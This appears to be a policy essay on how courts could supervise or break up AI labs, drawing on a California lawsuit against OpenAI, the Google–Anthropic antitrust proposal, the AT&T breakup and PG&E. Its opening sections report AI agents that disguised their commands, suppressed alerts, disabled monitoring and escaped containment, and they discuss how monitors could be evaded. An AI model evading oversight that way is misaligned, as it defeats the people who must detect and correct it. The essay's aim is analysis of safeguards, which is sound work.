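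Live monitoring seems to offer the most safety for the effort it takes. OpenAI already had monitors but did not run them, so a court could order it to use them on every high-risk test, with someone on duty who is allowed to stop the test. Suppose a company tests 20,000 agents and its monitors wrongly flag 1% of them. If each of those 200 false alarms takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours, or about a day's work for six people. A frontier lab can handle that, even if it has to pause some tests while people read the alerts.

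Getting a reliable record is harder. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. In early October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An order would therefore have to require a copy of the record that agents cannot reach. It should also not treat fewer alerts as success, because a company could reduce them by training its models until they stopped triggering the monitors, which might only teach the models to hide what they were doing.

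Outside auditors would answer questions that METR could not. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It has since called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. These investigations would need deep access and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

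A court could provide that access, have OpenAI pay the auditor through the court, and let the judge settle disputes over redactions. But the auditor would then hold details of unreleased models and unpatched security flaws that thieves and foreign governments would want. Few people can do the work, too. Staff who talked freely to invited researchers might want a lawyer present when talking to a court's auditor, especially after OpenAI fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

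The most dangerous thing Bonta could ask for is a broad ban on testing models without their safeguards. He alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it trains and experiments with models. Tests often require this, because a model trained to refuse requests for help with hacking will refuse a tester too, and the tester will learn very little about what it could do. Criminals may find a way around the refusals, or steal the weights and train the refusals away, so the lab needs to know beforehand how capable the model is.

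A ban could therefore make a lab look safer while it knew less about its models. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and evaluation after a preliminary judgement that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI would have had trouble reaching that judgement if it could only test a version that refused to hack.

A judge could instead allow these tests under stricter conditions. OpenAI might have to start with a few dozen agents, show that containment held, and get the committee's written approval before running thousands. This would limit the damage from an escape, but small tests can miss behaviour that appears only in large groups. The agents in July divided up work and ran projects that none of them could have completed alone, and a test of 30 agents might not have revealed this. The order should therefore let the lab run large tests once it has good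 containment and monitoring.

### When a safety finding becomes evidence

Bonta quotes OpenAI's own safety research against it. He cites its October report about agents disabling monitoring, and one from the following month that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable, as Boone describes. He also argues that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him show that it understood the danger. A company that had studied the problem less, or had not published its findings, would have given him less to quote.

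Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding information. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that he received little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an allegation of stonewalling. Attorneys general from other states have also written to OpenAI as a coalition to demand more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

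These two parts of the complaint give a lab opposing incentives. Suppose disclosing an escape costs a company $10 million in legal trouble, while concealing it costs $30 million if investigators find out. A company that cared only about money would disclose if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three. Lawsuits over concealment raise the cost of being caught, and subpoenas raise the chance of it. For incidents that leave traces on someone else's computers, the California suit probably encourages disclosure on balance.

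A lab can choose not to do safety research, and investigators can't find a study of how easily agents evade monitoring if the lab never ran it. If lawyers come to see such studies as evidence for the next plaintiff, they may advise against starting them or ask researchers to keep their conclusions vague. That would also hurt other labs, which use published findings to fix their own systems.

OpenAI has shown little sign of this so far. After Bonta had opened his investigation and served his subpoena, it published both of the reports he quotes. But those studies were probably well under way by then, and OpenAI had not yet seen its research quoted in a complaint. A better test will be what it and its competitors publish in 2027, particularly about failures that outsiders could not have discovered.

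Outside investigators face a related pressure. METR's team acknowledged that publishing criticism might discourage labs from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this concern had affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. But a company can decline to repeat a voluntary investigation, which is a strong argument for giving courts or regulators the power to require investigations.

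Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI's new test environments should not be usable as proof that it was negligent. The section does not clearly protect a research report about a danger that remains. Aviation law goes further by barring anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Investigators can then establish the cause of a crash without building the victims' legal case, and the victims can still sue using other evidence.

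A settlement with OpenAI could borrow from that approach. The company might report every escape to Bonta's office within days, with reduced penalties for incidents it reported promptly and full penalties for those it concealed. Bonta could also agree not to treat published research as proof of wrongdoing unless the company had ignored its own findings. Such an agreement would not bind Florida, the other states or private plaintiffs, so fuller protection would require legislation.

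## The proposal to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic

Two years before California sued a lab to change its testing, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of a case about web search. The order would have removed one of Anthropic's main investors, although Anthropic, unlike the lab California sued, had not been accused of anything.

### How a search case reached an AI lab

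The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, DC, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google had paid billions to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, as Mehta (2025) later summarised in *United States v. Google LLC*.

A judge in a monopoly case can forbid otherwise legal conduct if it might help the company rebuild its monopoly. The Justice Department thought Google could use AI that way, since people were starting to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. On 20 November 2024 it proposed that Google sell its web browser, Chrome, and be barred from acquiring, investing in or collaborating with any company that controls where people search for information, including through AI products. BNN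 Bloomberg (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the department meant the ban to cover Anthropic.

The proposed ban on "collaborating" was potentially more dangerous to Anthropic than the ban on "investing". Google also rented chips to Anthropic, so a broad reading of "collaborating" could have cut off its compute as well as its funding from Google.

Nover reports in *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* that Google had invested $3 billion for a stake of about 10%. The New York Times, using court filings, put the stake at 14% and reported that Google had no voting rights or board seat. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, which made the stake worth between $6 billion and $9 billion. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at that valuation, so a forced sale would have put roughly twice that amount of its stock on the market.

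In February 2025, Anthropic asked to be heard in the case. It told the court that the restrictions "would have serious consequences" for it, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. *Anthropic aims to intervene in Google search trial* (Vasant, 2025) reports that Anthropic also argued that a sale would harm competition more broadly. The reason, according to Godoy of Reuters, was that losing Google's investment would have given an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

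Anthropic had an obvious interest in claiming that a forced sale would have hurt it, but its finances support the claim. It spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A company that spends more than it earns has to keep finding investors, and they will offer less if a large shareholder is selling under a court deadline.

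The government dropped the proposal on 7 March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that evidence gathered since November had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of new deals instead. Godoy reported that Anthropic objected to that too, calling it a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies. This objection was weaker, because federal law already requires notice of most large mergers and most of those mergers go ahead.

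Judge Mehta never took Anthropic's evidence. The government had accepted a written brief from the company but opposed testimony from its co-founder Tom Brown, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reported that the judge refused Anthropic's request to give input on 4 April. Later that month an OpenAI executive, Nick Turley, testified for the government that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome. The judge therefore heard from a lab that hoped to gain from a breakup but not from the one the first proposal would have hurt. By then the immediate threat to Anthropic had passed, which makes the refusal easier to defend. If the government had kept its original proposal, the judge could have ordered the sale with very little evidence about its effect on Anthropic and none about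 safety.

### The September 2025 ruling

On 2 September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He wrote that the government had "overreached" in asking for assets that Google "did not use to effect any illegal restraints", according to NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains the legal test he applied, and the government failed both parts of it. It did not show a strong causal connection between owning Chrome and keeping the monopoly, and it did not show that milder remedies would probably fail.

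Google's stake in Anthropic would almost certainly have failed the same test, because the stake had nothing to do with Google's payments for default placement. The test would also hinder anyone trying to break up a lab through antitrust law. They would have to prove that the lab behaved illegally and also show evidence that its ownership or structure made the behaviour possible.

The judge chose conduct remedies instead. He banned exclusive distribution contracts (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025), but Google may still pay to be a default. Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index (its catalogue of web pages) and some data on which results users click. It must also supply them with search results and search ads on ordinary commercial terms while they build their own systems, according to the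 consultancy FGS Global. The remedies last six years.

The judge wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case," according to MLex. He noted that companies were putting "hundreds of billions of dollars in capital" into AI products that threatened traditional search, as Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports. If new rivals were already challenging Google, he had less reason to break it up. This is close to Anthropic's argument that well-funded AI companies are good for competition, although some of the funding he described came from Google.

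Critics thought he was too lenient. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges, most recently Judge Brinkema in the advertising case, have found Google guilty and left it intact. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies.

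Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A government victory would probably not revive the Anthropic proposal, which the government abandoned before the remedies trial.

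### When a shareholder also supplies the chips

Google's relationship with Anthropic has grown a great deal since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after its stock market listing in November 2026. Google's expected stake includes about $10 billion of stock that it agreed to buy alongside the listing.

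Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, as does Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum amounts that Anthropic must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
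| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031. Its commitments to all suppliers total about $895 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's financing depends on how its business performs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are secret, while Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. The chip company Broadcom lends Anthropic up to $42 billion, at 9% interest, to pay the rent on Broadcom's own equipment.

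The cloud companies also bring in customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through their online marketplaces, which collect customers' payments and pass them on, minus fees. EconoTimes quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

A court could order Google to sell its shares without changing any of these contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic can end the three cloud deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and can also drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Selling shares under a court order would presumably not be a breach, so Anthropic would still owe Google the full minimum. But Google would have less reason to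 be generous to Anthropic when chips ran short, because it would no longer share in Anthropic's gains and has its own Gemini models to train.

### What a forced sale would do now

Google's shares give it almost no influence over Anthropic, although the main argument for a sale is that a large competitor should not have any. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which generally has no votes. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company of their own, and a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Class N shares usually turn into voting shares when an outsider buys them, so a forced sale would give the buyers votes, though not enough to outvote the founders.

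Google has more influence through the money it has not yet paid than through the shares it already owns. If $30 billion depends on revenue, Anthropic's managers have a reason to release a model this quarter instead of next, even if nobody at Google asks them to. Selling Google's existing shares would not remove that pressure. An order forbidding competitors from attaching revenue targets to a lab's funding would do more for safety and cause less disruption, although stock market investors will also want revenue.

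The Supreme Court has previously considered the influence a shareholder can have without votes. In 1957 it held that the chemical company du Pont had broken antitrust law by owning 23% of General Motors, to which it sold paint and fabrics. A trial judge let du Pont keep the shares but took away most of its votes. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and ordered du Pont to give up the stock. The government cited the 1961 ruling in the search case. The comparison is imperfect because du Pont was a supplier using its shares to win a customer's business, though Google also sells to Anthropic.

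The harm from a sale would depend on how quickly Google had to sell. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported before the listing, a 13.7% stake would be worth about $132 billion. That is more than Anthropic raised in its listing, which was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If Google had to sell that much within months, the share price would probably fall, which would reduce the value of the stock that helps keep safety researchers at Anthropic. Du Pont avoided a sudden sale by distributing its General Motors shares to its own shareholders over several years, and a judge could let Google do the same.

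Losing Google as a future investor would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. If Anthropic had to replace the $30 billion with loans at Broadcom's rate of 9%, it would pay $2.7 billion a year in interest, or about 7% of what it spends on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic could afford that, since at the end of September, before the listing, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year.

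Losing Google's chips would be much worse. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Renting from several suppliers gives the company some protection, but Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who distinguishes between capacity that a lab has under contract and capacity that is running. In a shortage, a lab can't quickly replace a supplier of Google's size.

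Moving to other chips also creates work for safety staff. Engineers have to adapt the software that runs the model, and small mistakes can change its answers. In August 2025 an error on Anthropic's TPU servers made Claude insert Thai and Chinese characters into replies to English questions. That mistake was easy to notice, but a similar one that weakened a model's refusals might not be, so testers would need to repeat some of their work on the new hardware. Staff also have to protect each additional copy of the weights from theft.

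The government was probably right to drop the proposal in 2025, because Anthropic then depended on investors to pay for its compute. By late 2026 Anthropic could withstand a gradual sale of Google's shares, but the sale would achieve little because Anthropic now depends on Google mainly through the supply contracts.

### A technical committee for an AI lab

Judge Mehta ordered a technical committee to monitor Google's compliance. In December 2025 CNBC reported that its members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security. They can examine Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement, and they cannot work for Google or a competitor in the six months before they serve or the year after. They help decide which competitors may receive data and how to protect users' privacy, but the judge makes the final decisions.

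A committee like this would have the technical skill that ordinary monitors often lack. Its experts could check whether a lab had isolated its test agents, switched on its monitoring, and given testers the finished model instead of an earlier version. These are questions of fact that an engineer with access to the lab's records could often settle within days.

Experts would be less help in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, the question that made Musk's "safety-first" injunction so hard to enforce. Committee members might disagree about that for the same reasons the lab's own staff do.

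Court supervision can also be too slow for an AI lab. In 2002, the settlement of an earlier monopoly case against Microsoft set up a three-member technical committee. Microsoft had to document how its software communicated, so that competitors' products could work with Windows. The committee kept finding faults in the documents, and supervision that should have ended in 2007 lasted until 2011. The experts caught poor work that lawyers might have missed, but an AI lab would have replaced its models many times in those nine years. The Google case is also moving slowly. In October 2026, thirteen months after the ruling, Google was still complaining that enforcers wanted measures beyond what the judge had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. An order against a lab would need short deadlines, perhaps ten working days for a technical committee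 to report on each new model.

Finding members would be hard because many people who can evaluate a frontier model work for a lab or hope to, and a year's ban on joining one could cost them a lot of pay. A court could recruit from universities, government testing institutes and nonprofit evaluators. It could also relax the rule for former employees who have sold their shares, since people who have never worked at a lab may not know where to look.

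The Microsoft settlement barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court, much as aviation law does with accident reports. For an AI lab, such a rule would need an exception allowing the committee to tell the judge the same day if it learned that the lab was about to release a model that had failed a dangerous-capability test.

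## The breakup of AT&amp;T

Four decades before Judge Mehta declined to break up Google in 2025, another judge on the same Washington court oversaw the breakup of AT&T. AT&T's companies, known together as the Bell System, employed about a million people. They provided more than 85% of the country's local telephone service and made 82% of its telephone equipment, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). They also ran Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor.

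Much of the Bell System's research earned nothing for years, so telephone customers paid for it, much as a frontier lab's customers and investors pay for its safety research. AT&T also had to keep the telephones working while it broke itself up.

### Two decrees

The government first tried a conduct remedy. It sued in 1949 to make AT&T give up Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, but settled in 1956 for a consent decree that left the company intact. AT&T agreed to do business only in regulated communications and to license its patents to anyone who asked, free for existing patents and at a reasonable royalty for later ones.

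Competitors kept complaining because they had to connect to Bell's local networks to sell telephones or long-distance calls, and Bell's local companies often refused to connect them. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in January 1982, with the trial under way, AT&T agreed to give up the local networks. Judge Harold Greene could only accept or reject the settlement, but he threatened to reject it and obtained ten changes before signing it that August, as Gilroy (1984) explains in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*.

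On 1 January 1984, AT&T's 22 local companies became seven independent regional companies, nicknamed the Baby Bells. They took 77% of the Bell System's assets and 60 to 70% of its staff. AT&T kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and gained the right to sell computers. Its shareholders received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they owned, so nobody had to find a buyer for $115.5 billion of assets. A court could also divide a lab by giving its shareholders shares in each new company.

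The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required AT&T to give the local companies research, manufacturing and other support on a priority basis during a transition lasting until September 1987. The decree also required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Before the breakup, one AT&T office in Washington had arranged everything the military needed. Afterwards, the government put staff from the different companies together in a "war room", according to a seminar record, the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's *Research at Bell* (1984).

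Greene kept authority over the case, and within months of the split several regional companies were asking him for permission to enter new businesses. In 1988 he let them move further into information services, but said the same week that strict controls must remain because the companies were still behaving anti-competitively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*. His supervision lasted twelve years after the separation, until Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, so the Supreme Court's description of divestiture as "relatively easy to administer" fits AT&T poorly.

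### Dividing the laboratory's staff

The regional companies needed engineers of their own, so they jointly founded Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. About 4,000 of its employees had volunteered to move from Bell Labs, according to a company history, *Telcordia Technologies Inc*. Alan Chynoweth, who ran applied research at Bellcore, told the magazine *Physics Today* that about half of the Bell Labs people he tried to recruit accepted. Offers of promotion helped. He started with about 350 researchers and a budget of $72 million.

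Bell Labs kept about 18,000 people, as many as it had employed in 1980, and was planning new buildings. There was no revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. But Bell's researchers had years of notice, and few could have joined a rival for a life-changing sum. An AI lab that took two years to separate would probably lose many of its safety researchers to competitors before the court decided which part of the lab they belonged to.

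Greene also had to decide what to do about pensions. Equipment makers worried that Bellcore's staff would favour AT&T, their old employer, when testing products. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1983), he wrote that this worry would be much more plausible if the staff still depended on AT&T for their retirement. He approved dividing the pension plans among the new companies and ending most free movement of staff between them after a year. If a court split a lab, its safety staff would have a similar conflict. Shares in both halves would protect their savings but also give them a financial interest in a company whose models they might have to criticise.

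The breakup made research less open almost at once. Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, told the MIT seminar that new discoveries might be patented before they were published, and that published reports might become much less technical. Some scientists who had worked together for years now had different employers. In one case, Bellcore wanted to publish joint results but had to wait because Bell Labs intended to apply for patents first. A similar delay in safety research could be dangerous, since other developers may need to know about a flaw immediately.

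Bell Labs also stopped most of its economics research when AT&T gave up its most heavily regulated business, though nobody had ordered it to. It had employed economists mainly to study regulation. An AI lab's research on, say, the long-term effects of AI on society could disappear in the same way if the lab were split and neither successor had a reason to pay for it.

### More invention, mostly at other companies

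Watzinger and Schnitzer examined whether the breakup increased invention in telecommunications. They compared 232 fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 closely related fields in which it had received fewer. Patenting in the two groups moved in parallel until 1982, when AT&T announced the settlement, and then diverged.

The estimate of the effect on Bell itself compares it with a hypothetical similar company that stayed intact. This company's patent count combines those of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's record before 1982. For highly cited patents, meaning the top tenth in each field and year, the comparison uses a different mix, more than half of it General Motors and DuPont.

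*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied the 1956 decree by comparing inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. The table shows its result, taken from Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper, alongside those for the AT&T breakup and the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil.

| Court action | What the researchers counted | Estimated change |
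|---|---|---|
| AT&T breakup | US patents in Bell's fields by inventors living in the US | 19% more, or 1,065 a year |
| AT&T breakup | Patents from AT&T, Bellcore and the Baby Bells | 24% fewer, or 107 a year |
| AT&T breakup | Highly cited patents from those companies | 37% more, or 16 a year |
| 1956 patent licensing | Inventions building on Bell's patents | 17% more |
| Standard Oil breakup | Patents in oil technologies | 15% more |

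The estimated overall rise is 19%, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Companies that already held patents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the rise. Inventors also spread their work over more kinds of technology, which suggests that Bell had been trying too few approaches.

Other changes in the same years could explain part of the rise. For example, the United States created a specialised patent appeals court in 1982, which may have encouraged companies to file more patents. But telecommunications companies unconnected with Bell also increased their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which a greater tendency to file patents would not explain.

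The estimates for Bell alone are less certain because IBM makes up 49% of the imaginary Bell in the main comparison. The government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the same day in January 1982 that it settled with AT&T. If the end of that lawsuit freed IBM to invent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

The 1956 licensing decree helped mainly young and small companies, and only outside telecommunications. An electronics firm could use a free Bell patent to make something new. But a firm that made telephone switches still had to sell them to Bell's local companies, which bought nearly everything from Western Electric. After the breakup, the local companies bought more from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

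A court might therefore be able to spread safety methods without breaking up a lab, by ordering it to license its monitoring software and test designs free of charge, as AT&T had to license its patents. Other developers would not face an obstacle like Bell's purchasing habits, because they could use the tools on their own models without selling anything to the lab.

### Long-term research at Bell Labs

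Five years after the breakup, Bell Labs seemed to be thriving, although many people had expected the breakup to ruin it. AT&T had raised its research and development budget from about $2 billion a year to about $2.7 billion, according to a 1989 Fortune article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote, and inflation explains less than half of the increase. Basic research still received about 10% of the laboratory's budget. Scientists later won four Nobel Prizes for work done there between 1982 and 1990, although one was for a discovery made before the breakup.

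The patent data end in 1990, however, and the decline came later. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1995 that Bell Labs had shrunk considerably. That year AT&T decided to split again, this time voluntarily, and most of the laboratory went to the equipment business that became Lucent. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) found that support for telecommunications research had fallen in the preceding years. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, argue that small firms and universities can't fully replace large corporate laboratories, which combined many disciplines on the scale that hard technical problems require.

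The breakup probably contributed to this decline by changing how research was funded. Before 1984, Bell Labs research received part of a charge of about 2.5% on telephone bills. Customers couldn't switch to another telephone company, so the money arrived every year whatever the researchers discovered. Afterwards AT&T had to fund research from a business that faced competition. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* (2005) judged it unreasonable to expect a public company in that position to spend so much on long-term research. But AT&T's managers also chose to split the company in 1995, and the telecommunications crash of 2001 hurt Lucent badly, so the decline can't be attributed to the decree alone.

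Safety research at an AI lab has never had income as secure as Bell's, but the delay before Bell Labs declined is still a warning. A judge who checked on Bell Labs five years after the breakup would have found larger budgets and excellent science, and might have concluded that the danger had passed.

### The outages of 1990 and 1991

On 15 January 1990, about half of AT&T's long-distance calls failed. A switch in New York had shut down briefly to correct a minor fault. When it came back, its messages triggered a programming error in neighbouring switches, which shut down and restarted in turn. The disruption spread to all 114 of AT&T's long-distance switches and lasted about nine hours. AT&T had installed the faulty software a month earlier.

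In June and July 1991, local service failed for millions of customers in and around Washington, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and San Francisco. The regional companies there used signalling computers made by DSC Communications, which had changed a few lines of code and skipped its full set of tests because the change was small. That September, power equipment failed at an AT&T centre in Manhattan. The backup batteries ran down for hours while nobody responded to the alarms, and air traffic controllers at New York's three main airports lost many of their communications.

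The breakup cannot have directly caused the failure of January 1990, because AT&T wrote the software, built the switches and ran the network, as it would have done if the Bell System had stayed whole. The same is true of the Manhattan power failure. The breakup even limited the damage in January, since callers who knew the right code could use a competitor such as MCI.

The breakup is more closely connected to the local failures of 1991. Before 1984, the regional companies would probably have bought their signalling computers from Western Electric. The breakup let them choose DSC and left each company responsible for checking what it bought. But AT&T's own software had failed the year before, so buying from Western Electric would not have guaranteed safety.

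Competition might also have made everyone hurry. IEEE Spectrum describes the old AT&T as a company whose engineers put reliability before speed and often took a decade or more to introduce a feature across the network. By 1989 the president of Bell Labs said the labs were turning ideas into products about 30% faster. A slower AT&T would plausibly have tested its software more thoroughly, but no one has shown that the extra speed led to the error.

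A comparison of outages before and after 1984 would help, but the Federal Communications Commission did not require systematic outage reports until 1992. In 1975, a fire in a Bell System switching centre in Manhattan cut off about 170,000 telephones. Bell brought in thousands of its own workers, diverted equipment that Western Electric had been making for other cities, and restored service in a little over three weeks. The breakup probably harmed this ability to direct everyone at once more than it harmed the reliability of any single machine.

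The commission tried to restore some coordination by setting up the Network Reliability Council, which first met in early 1992, eight years after the separation. Executives from competing telephone companies and their suppliers compared failures and agreed on ways to prevent them. A court that split a lab could avoid that delay by requiring the successors to report escapes and security flaws to each other from the first day.

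### Where a lab could be divided

AT&T was easier to divide than a lab would be, because it already had separate local companies with their own buildings, customers and managers. *United States v. Microsoft*, a 2001 paper about the attempt to break up Microsoft, rejected the argument that AT&T's successful breakup showed Microsoft could be split successfully too. It pointed out that AT&T had plenty of managers to help it cope with the change. A lab has even fewer existing divisions to split along, because its products share the same few models.

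The nearest equivalent to the AT&T decree would split a frontier AI developer into a laboratory that trains models and a company that sells products. The laboratory would keep the weights and the safety researchers, and the product company would pay to use the models. Only one organisation would then hold the most dangerous technology. But the laboratory would depend on the product company for money, and might drop research that the company did not value.

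A court could deal with that by copying the old charge on telephone bills and requiring the product company to spend 2.5% of its revenue on safety research at the laboratory. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, that would be $325 million a year. The amount would grow with sales, and managers could not cut it when a competitor released something better. They could still relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so someone would have to check how the laboratory spent the money.

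### Copying the weights

A court might instead create two competing labs. It couldn't divide a model between them, because half of a model's weights are useless without the rest. Either only one lab would get the model, or each would get a complete copy.

Greene faced a milder version of this problem with Bell's patents. AT&T kept them, and he gave the local companies free use of all existing patents and any issued in the next five years, partly because those companies had helped pay for the research. The local companies could pass the rights to a manufacturer only for products and services the decree allowed them to provide. This worked well because patents are public, so letting a second company use one reveals no secret. The owner can also usually examine what a company sells to find out whether it has broken the terms.

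Weights are secret, and a company can misuse them without selling anything. A court could allow the second lab to run a model but forbid it to train the model further or give it to anyone else. If employees broke that rule on the lab's own computers, outsiders might never know. A judge also could not correct a mistake later by recalling the copied weights.

A second copy also gives thieves a second target. Suppose, for illustration, that the original lab has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen. If a new lab with less experienced security staff has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 14.5%, nearly three times the original 5%. The increase could be smaller in practice, since some labs already share their models with cloud companies, as OpenAI does with Microsoft. But a cloud company that serves a finished model adds less danger than a second developer with the staff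 and chips to make it more capable.

The two labs would start with identical copies of the model and half a safety team each, so at first one set of test results would serve both. As each lab trained its copy further, the models would diverge and need separate tests. If both labs released new models as often as the original had, each release would get half as many testers. Some specialist teams might be too small to staff two labs properly, such as a team of three who understand how a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

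Two teams might still notice things that one would miss. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that inventors tried more approaches after the breakup, which gives this idea some support. But their finding covers all kinds of telecommunications technology, and patents reward inventions that a company can sell. In AI, the same effect could produce a wider range of dangerous abilities sooner, without a matching increase in work to control them. A split would be safer if the court gave the weights to only one lab and let the other rent access through the first lab's servers while it trained its own model. AT&T's duty to support the local companies until 1987 is a precedent for this, although the second lab would depend on a competitor in the meantime.

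The court could also keep the safety researchers together in a laboratory that both companies owned, as the Baby Bells owned Bellcore. Each regional company paid a seventh of the cost of Bellcore's applied research, and a council of one vice-president from each company voted on the programme. The arrangement lasted about a decade. In 1995 the owners were selling Bellcore, which had 6,000 employees and a budget of about $1 billion, because they no longer wanted to share their strategies, according to Lightwave's *Bellcore sell-off* (1995).

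The Baby Bells at first served different parts of the country, while two AI companies would compete for the same customers immediately. The AI companies would probably want to leave a joint laboratory much sooner than the Baby Bells did. The order would have to set the laboratory's funding for a fixed number of years, give its staff access to both companies' unreleased models, and forbid either owner to withdraw or sell without the judge's permission.

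## PG&amp;E under criminal probation and bankruptcy

The AT&T decree was meant to increase competition, with reliability a side issue, but a federal court supervised Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) mainly to improve safety. PG&E supplies gas and electricity to most of northern and central California. Between 2017 and 2022 it served a term of criminal probation, went through bankruptcy, and replaced its chief executive and most of its board twice. Fires started by its equipment killed more than 100 people in those years. Its power lines have started far fewer fires since then, mostly, it seems, because engineers changed a setting on existing equipment.

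### Six convictions and a bankruptcy

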